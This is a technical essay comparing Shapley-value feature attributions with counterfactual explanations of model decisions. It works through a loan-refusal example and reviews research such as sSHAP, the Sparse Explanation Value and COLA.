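Some of the same critics now defend the Shapley value and blame the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example that is harder to dismiss than long employment. A model returns 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, it returns −1/2 or 3/2, depending on whether feature 2 is 0 or 1. Both features are 1 in the case explained, so the prediction is 1 and feature 1 alone guarantees it. With both values of each feature equally likely, the expected outputs are

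$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac34,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=\tfrac54,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

Feature 1's two effects (1/4 and −1/4) cancel, as in the earlier example, so its Shapley value is zero and feature 2's is the whole gap of 1/4. But here feature 1 determines the prediction by itself, despite its value of zero.

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a decision tree with four features in which two features together guarantee the prediction. Both have Shapley values of zero, while the two irrelevant features receive −0.042 and −0.208. The values sum to −0.25 and the prediction is 1, so the average output must be 1.25. The average can exceed 1 only because the tree has more than two classes and the calculation treats their labels as quantities. Renumbering the classes could change the values. Explaining the probability of one class instead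 would avoid this part of the problem.

Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the expected output with value functions based on whether the prediction stays the same. (For numerical outputs, the user sets a tolerance.) Two of them are

$$v_s(S)=P\bigl(\text{same prediction}\mid X_S=x_S\bigr),\qquad v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_s(S)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one new game, the value of $S$ is the precision of a rule that fixes the features in $S$. In another, the value is 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Both games use the ordinary Shapley formula, so all four axioms still hold for them.

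With $v_a$, a feature contributes only when it completes a sufficient set. Its Shapley value is the share of all feature orderings in which it does so, and is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 receives 1 and feature 2 receives zero. In the four-feature example, the three relevant features receive 1/3 each. The table gives the values for the refused applicant.

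| Feature | Shapley value of the score | Minimal sufficient sets containing it | Shapley value with $v_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.16 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Long employment | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Card balance near its limit | +0.10 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Short credit history | +0.08 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.07 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Loan amount | +0.06 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Few accounts | +0.04 | 6 | 0.06 |
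| Recent change of address | +0.03 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Total | +0.42 | – | 1.00 |

The seven harmful features keep the same order under the new values, and long employment drops off the list. But the list still has seven entries, because every harmful feature completes a sufficient set in some order of arrival. The applicant also can no longer tell from the values how far each feature moved the score.

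Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing values with $v_a$ is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values take only polynomial time to compute. They therefore offer a practical version, sSHAP, which runs the SHAP software on a function that returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it doesn't. They tested both methods on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and sSHAP did so in none.

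These trees came from the critics' earlier work on the flaws of SHAP, so we can't use the 43 cases to estimate how often the problem arises in practice. The success of sSHAP doesn't generalise either, since it estimates Shapley values for $v_s$ rather than $v_a$. When a model returns only 0 or 1, using $v_s$ either leaves the original Shapley values unchanged or reverses their signs. In the four-feature example, the irrelevant feature would receive −0.17 and the others 0.12 each, so it would still rank first by absolute value.

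## Sets of features whose change alters the decision

A sufficient set lists features that are enough to keep a decision the same, but a refused applicant may care more about what would have to be different for the lender to say yes. A *counterfactual set* is a set of features whose change would alter the decision. Like a sufficient set, it doesn't assign amounts to features.

### Finding the smallest set

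Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, require two things of such a set. Resetting all its features to their reference values must change the decision, and resetting only some of them must not. If $F$ is the decision and $x_{E\to r}$ is the case with the features in $E$ reset, the conditions are

$$F(x_{E\to r})\neq F(x),\qquad F(x_{E'\to r})=F(x)\ \text{ for every } E'\subsetneq E.$$

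The second condition, irreducibility, excludes superfluous features. The definition extends a 2014 method in which Martens and Provost explained a document's classification by searching for words whose removal would change it.

To change the decision, the refused applicant's score has to fall by at least 0.205, from 0.72 to 0.515 or below. Resetting missed payments lowers it by only 0.16, and no other single feature lowers it more. Resetting both features in any one of four pairs lowers it enough.

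| Features reset | New score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments, card balance | 0.46 |
| Missed payments, short credit history | 0.48 |
| Missed payments, recent credit applications | 0.49 |
| Missed payments, loan amount | 0.50 |

Eleven larger sets also meet the definition, eight with three features and three with four, so an irreducible set is not always one of the smallest. For example, resetting missed payments, few accounts and the change of address gives 0.49, and all three changes are necessary.

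To find such sets, Fernández-Loría and colleagues first try changing each feature alone. They then take the combination with the lowest score so far and try adding each remaining feature to it. When a combination changes the decision, they check its subsets for a smaller one that also does, record the result and continue searching. For the loan, the search tries eight single features, then adds each of the other seven to missed payments, and finds that changing missed payments and card balance together alters the decision. The procedure is fast, but it can miss the smallest set when features interact.

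Every counterfactual set must contain at least one feature from every set that guarantees the decision, because a guaranteeing set left unchanged would still guarantee it. The applicant's missed payments, card balance and short credit history guarantee refusal, so approval requires changing at least one of the three.

### Few changes or small changes

Many methods look instead for the closest case with a different decision, which often changes a lot of features. Suppose each feature can move part of the way to its reference value, and the score changes in proportion. If $t_j$ is the fraction of the way that feature $j$ moves, the closest approved applicant in ordinary (Euclidean) distance solves

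$$\min_t \sum_j t_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \phi_j t_j=0.205,\qquad\text{so}\quad t_j=\frac{0.205\,\phi_j}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}\approx 3.04\,\phi_j.$$

All eight features change. Missed payments move 49% of the way, the card balance 30% and the change of address 9%. Employment has a negative value, so it moves 36% in the other direction, meaning the applicant would need to have been in the job even longer. The distance is 0.79, compared with 1.09 if only missed payments and the card balance can change. Spreading the change over all eight features shortens the distance because half a change, once squared, counts only a quarter as much as a whole one.

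Minimising the sum of the absolute changes removes that advantage. In this example, it would change only missed payments, though by 28% more than a full reset. But it can still spread the change over several features if each feature's effect weakens the further it is changed. Minimising the number of changed features, regardless of how much each one changes, is the only one of these criteria that directly targets the length of the explanation.

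*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to move features to typical values. It cites experiments on images by Delaney and colleagues, in which the counterfactuals people made looked like typical members of the other class. The closest counterfactuals, by contrast, tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where a case's class may be unclear.

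### Large weights that don't affect the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use three small models to show why Shapley values can't replace counterfactual sets. Each has three features that are all 1 in the case explained and 0 in the reference, and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. The first model's score is

$$A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3,$$

which is 22 for this case. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so feature 3 appears to matter most. Yet it never affects the decision. If feature 1 or 2 is present, the score is already high enough, and if neither is, feature 3 adds nothing.

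Explaining the decision instead of the score corrects this, but the values still don't show how the features affect the decision:

| Score | Shapley values of the decision | Counterfactual sets |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {1, 2} |
| $A_1A_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {1} and {2} |
| $(A_1+A_2)(1-A_3)-A_1A_2(2-3A_3)$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {1}, {2} and {3} |

In the first model, both features have to change to reverse the decision, while in the second, changing either one is enough. In the third, changing feature 3 alone would reverse the decision, though its Shapley value is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. The values are correct in every row, but averaging over the orders in which features arrive hides the differences between the three situations.

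The same thing happened with real data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 Lending Club loans, trained a logistic regression with 12 features on 70% of them and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a default probability above 23%. SHAP gave the loan amount the largest value for all four refused loans they compared. But the first loan had six counterfactual sets and the fourth had fifteen, and they shared only the set containing the loan amount alone.

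They then allowed only the fourth applicant's loan amount and income to change. Each had a Shapley value of 0.5, and changing either would have reversed the refusal. When they made the limit 2.5 percentage points stricter, both had to change to reverse the refusal, but each Shapley value stayed at 0.5.

The third study used two models together to decide which households should get a letter from a charity. The system multiplied the probability of a donation, predicted by one model, by the donation's size, predicted by the other. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size, yet it belonged to all six counterfactual sets for the decision. Separate Shapley explanations of the two models would not have shown that every set included this feature.

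### Why a user sees an advertisement

Counterfactual sets have a practical advantage when there are thousands of features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used data on 587,745 American Facebook users, with one feature for each of 10,822 pages a user might have Liked. A logistic regression predicted whether someone was over 50, and an imaginary firm advertised to the 1% of users with the highest predicted probability, which meant anyone above 41.1%.

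One of the targeted users was 34 years old, had Liked 64 pages and had a predicted probability of 42%. The researchers ran SHAP five times on the decision, with 4,100 samples each time, more than the software's default. The three pages with the largest values varied between runs, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all five. Getting the same three pages in every run took eight times as many samples, which raised the time per run from 3 to 21 seconds.

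The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found five sets of one page each: Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and Brain Pickings. If any one of these Likes had been removed, the user would not have seen the advertisement.

The researchers repeated the test with 500 targeted users. The more pages a user had Liked, the fewer of the top three pages stayed the same across five runs of SHAP. For the users with the most Likes, usually only one stayed the same. Counterfactual sets also grew with the number of Likes but remained small relative to it. Finding one set for each user took about 15 seconds in total. Running SHAP five times for each user took about an hour, so running it once for each would have taken about 12 minutes.

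This experiment shows a problem with sampling, not with exact Shapley values. For the log odds of a logistic regression, one can calculate the interventional values without sampling, as in the loan model. The researchers needed samples because they explained the yes-or-no decision. The counterfactual search returns the same first answer every time because it contains no randomness, but other answers may exist. The 34-year-old was less than one percentage point above the limit, which helps explain why one page was enough to change the decision.

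The shortest set can also be unhelpful if it contains pages the user barely remembers. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore assign each feature a penalty and search for the largest change in score per unit of penalty. When they penalized obscure pages heavily, one user's first explanation changed from two little-known pages to four popular ones, including Pink Floyd and American Idol.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

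Sun and colleagues use the size of the smallest set as a measure, which they call the *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV). They represent every mixture of the case and the reference as a corner of a hypercube. For the loan, the hypercube has 256 corners, one for each coalition in the Shapley calculation. All eight features have the applicant's values at one corner and reference values at the opposite corner, and moving along an edge changes one feature from one value to the other.

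SEV− is the smallest number of the refused applicant's features that we must reset to the reference applicant's values to get an approval. SEV+ is the smallest number of the refused applicant's values that we must give the reference applicant to get a refusal. Both are 2 in the loan example, and the same four pairs of features achieve them. One pair is missed payments and the card balance, which we already found to be a sufficient set. The pair that includes the loan amount only just passes the limit, at 0.52.

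The two measures agree here because the limit is almost halfway between 0.30 and 0.72. If the lender refused everyone above 0.40, missed payments alone would get the reference applicant refused, so SEV+ would be 1. The refused applicant would have to reset three features, so SEV− would be 3. SEV therefore depends both on how the model uses its features and on how far the case and the reference are from the limit.

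The search is breadth-first: it tests each change alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and stops at the first set that alters the decision, so it can't miss a smaller one. For the loan it needs at most 8 + 28 = 36 tests. With a hundred features, there are 161,700 sets of three, so the method is practical only when a small set is enough. On credit data from FICO with 23 features, 62% of searches took less than half a second, but the slowest took 69 seconds even though the researchers stopped at sets of six.

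Sun and colleagues tested logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks on six datasets covering income, credit (two datasets), reoffending, deaths in intensive care and hospital readmission. Most SEV+ and SEV− averages were below three without any special training. On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, SEV+ averaged 1.0 to 1.1 and SEV− 1.3 to 1.7. But SEV+ averaged 4.3 to 5.3 on the intensive-care data, and SEV− averaged 3.6 for boosted trees on the FICO credit data.

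A model can use every feature and still make decisions that changing one or two of them would reverse. On the income data, a lasso regression with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95. A regression trained to reduce SEV+ reached 1.00 with no coefficients at zero.

Resetting features one by one in order of importance is a poor substitute for the search. On the reoffending data (COMPAS), Sun and colleagues found that this method, using the order from SHAP or LIME, reset about half of the seven features on average before the decision changed. In the loan example, resetting two features is enough, but following the absolute Shapley values would reset four: missed payments, then employment (which raises the score again), then the card balance and the credit history.

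### Training for short explanations

A lender could also train its model so that fewer changes reverse a decision. To lower SEV−, Sun and colleagues add this term to the usual training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\max\Bigl(\min_j\, g\bigl(x_i\text{ with feature }j\text{ reset}\bigr),\;T\Bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the model's score, $T$ is the decision limit and $n_+$ is the number of cases above the limit. For each case, the term uses the single reset that lowers the score most. For the refused applicant, that is resetting missed payments, which gives a score of 0.56, so training pushes this score down until it reaches 0.515. A similar term lowers SEV+. Another term keeps the reference below the limit, because otherwise resetting features might not change the decision.

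| Data and model | Measure | Average before | Average after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | SEV+ | 2.97 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Intensive care, neural network | SEV+ | 4.27 | 2.34 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| German Credit, neural network | SEV− | 1.58 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| FICO, boosted trees | SEV− | 3.58 | 1.84 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| FICO, neural network | SEV− | 2.83 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
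| Readmission, logistic regression | SEV− | 1.53 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Accuracy hardly falls in the first three rows but drops by four to six percentage points in the others, although Sun and colleagues say the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. If one change reverses every refusal, a single error in someone's file may also be enough to cause a refusal.

### Which set to show

The refused applicant has four smallest sets, so a lender that sends only one has to choose. The problem is mild here, because the lender could write "your missed payments, together with any one of" the other four features, but it can be much worse in other cases. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, points out that a single counterfactual suggests too much certainty, because another may be almost as close, and that dozens or hundreds leave people without a clear message. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply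 that the lender can rank the sets by how useful they are to the reader.

How useful a set is depends on which features the applicant can change. All four pairs include missed payments, which nobody can undo. Without missed payments, the smallest sets have three features. If we also exclude the length of the credit history, which takes years to increase, two sets of three remain. The applicant could reduce the card balance, wait for the recent applications to lose their effect, and either ask for a smaller loan or open more accounts. Opening accounts might involve new applications, though, so asking for a smaller loan looks better. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such causal links between features can make some changes on the hypercube impossible.

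Excluding features from explanations can leave no set whose change alters the decision. When Sun and colleagues excluded sex and age from explanations of reoffending predictions, they could not reverse 34% of the high-risk predictions by changing the other features. Special training reduced this to about 3% but lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.65. They warn that excluding features can also hide a model's bias, since those features never appear in an explanation.

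The answer also depends on the reference. If the lender uses the applicants who only just qualified, the three largest harmful values are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.06. Their sum is 0.20, slightly less than the 0.205 needed, so the smallest set has four features instead of two. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a clearer effect in the Lending Club data. One applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than a regression predicted for similar approved applicants. The loan amount alone explained the refusal when the reference was the average, but the only explanation under the regression's predictions was an income $32,568 lower than expected.

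Using any approved case as the reference can produce absurd advice. Sun and colleagues tested DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals, on the reoffending data. For one person, it produced a counterfactual in which raising the number of juvenile crimes from one to five led to a lower-risk prediction. Resetting features to typical values instead produced a counterfactual with one prior offence rather than two.

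Counterfactual sets leave out features that already help the applicant. Long employment is in none of the applicant's fifteen sets, because resetting it raises the score. But if the applicant reset missed payments and the card balance and also lost the benefit of long employment, the score would be 0.58 and the lender would refuse again. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a similar case from Barocas and colleagues, in which someone changes jobs to earn more and then can't get a mortgage because the new job is too recent. A lender could prevent this by also telling the applicant what must stay the same, and the −0.12 for long employment in the Shapley explanation shows that this is the feature to mention.

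### Letting Shapley values choose the changes

Shapley values can also shorten a counterfactual. You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, start with the output of any program that generates counterfactuals and keep only some of its changes. Their method, COLA, has four steps:

1. Generate counterfactuals for one or more cases.
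2. Match each case to one or more counterfactuals so that the total squared change is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport.
3. Compute Shapley values for each case with its matched counterfactuals as the reference.
4. Draw a fixed number of features at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute Shapley values, and change only those.

Using a set of proposed changes as the reference makes the Shapley values relevant to those changes. Suppose a program proposes new values for five of the refused applicant's features: missed payments, card balance, credit history, number of accounts and change of address. Their Shapley values are then 0.16, 0.10, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, and the other three features, which the proposal leaves unchanged, get zero. The first two changes alone are enough for approval.

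You et al. tested COLA on four datasets with five generators and twelve types of model. The table shows how many changes COLA needed per case and what share of the original changes that was. An effect of 80% means that the gap between the model's outputs and the target outputs shrank by 80%, which isn't the same as reversing 80% of the decisions.

| Dataset | Changes for 80% of the effect | Changes for the full effect |
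|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.70 (24%) | 3.13 (45%) |
| Hotel bookings | 2.50 (15%) | 4.44 (26%) |
| COMPAS | 1.25 (15%) | 2.45 (30%) |
| FICO | 2.35 (13%) | 7.75 (45%) |

None of the other ways of choosing features reached the full effect. Shapley values with the training data as the reference, the usual choice in SHAP, did especially badly. A feature may explain why someone differs from the average borrower even if the proposed counterfactual doesn't change it.

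COLA can only keep or drop the changes it receives. The closest approved applicant in the earlier calculation differs in all eight features, and the changes are just large enough to total 0.205, so dropping any helpful one would bring back the refusal. In a comparison with exact solutions on the German Credit data, COLA came close to the best possible result when DiCE supplied the counterfactuals, but a gap remained when the counterfactuals were similar cases from the data.

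Watson combines Shapley values with counterfactual explanations. He lets the user describe which counterfactuals are relevant, such as people of a similar age who got a better score, and computes Shapley values against that group. These values summarise many counterfactuals in one list, though the list isn't necessarily short.

### When the two kinds of explanation agree

One can also turn counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changes. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that these counts equal Shapley values under three conditions:

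- The value function uses the decision (1 or 0) instead of the score, with the counterfactuals as the reference.
- Each counterfactual distributes a total of 1 equally among the features it changes.
- Every counterfactual is irreducible. (The paper calls this "maximal sparsity", but another irreducible counterfactual may have fewer changes.)

The proof starts with the counterfactual that resets the applicant's missed payments and card balance. Restoring either one brings back the refusal, so whichever is restored first gets all the credit. Each is first in half of the orders, so each receives 1/2. With $c$ changed features, each receives $1/c$, which is also its share of the count. Averaging over several counterfactuals preserves this equality.

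Without irreducibility, the counting scores and the Shapley values can differ a lot. In an example from Albini and colleagues, a model returns 1 if feature 1 is 1 and either feature 2 is 1 or features 3 and 4 are both 1. Feature 5 has no effect on the model's output. All the features are 1, and a counterfactual sets the first five to 0. Counting gives each of the five a score of 1/5, while the Shapley values for features 1 to 5 are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

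The paper says that this counterfactual can be reduced to changes in features 1 and 2, or in 1, 3 and 4, but these are the sets that guarantee the original result. Changing feature 1 alone would reverse it, as would changing 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. The theorem still holds, but the example shows that information is lost when the two methods agree. If we keep only the change to feature 1, both methods give that feature all the credit and omit the smaller roles of features 2, 3 and 4.

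Albini and colleagues measured how much unnecessary changes affect feature rankings. They trained boosted trees on FICO, Lending Club and income data, used the 100 nearest cases with the other decision as counterfactuals, and compared the rankings before and after removing unnecessary changes from the counterfactuals. For simple counts, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.77, so the two rankings were sometimes almost unrelated. For Shapley values, it was between 0.43 and 0.84. Simple counts are therefore a poor guide to what a model uses without first removing the unnecessary changes. However, removing them can make the counterfactuals less realistic, and this effect was clearest on the Lending Club data.

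Even irreducible counterfactuals don't determine a single list, because someone has to choose which ones to include. Using the refused applicant's four pairs gives missed payments a value of 1/2, and the card balance, credit history, recent applications and loan amount 1/8 each. Using all fifteen sets gives the card balance and credit history 0.18 each and missed payments only 0.16, although missed payments are the only feature in every smallest set.
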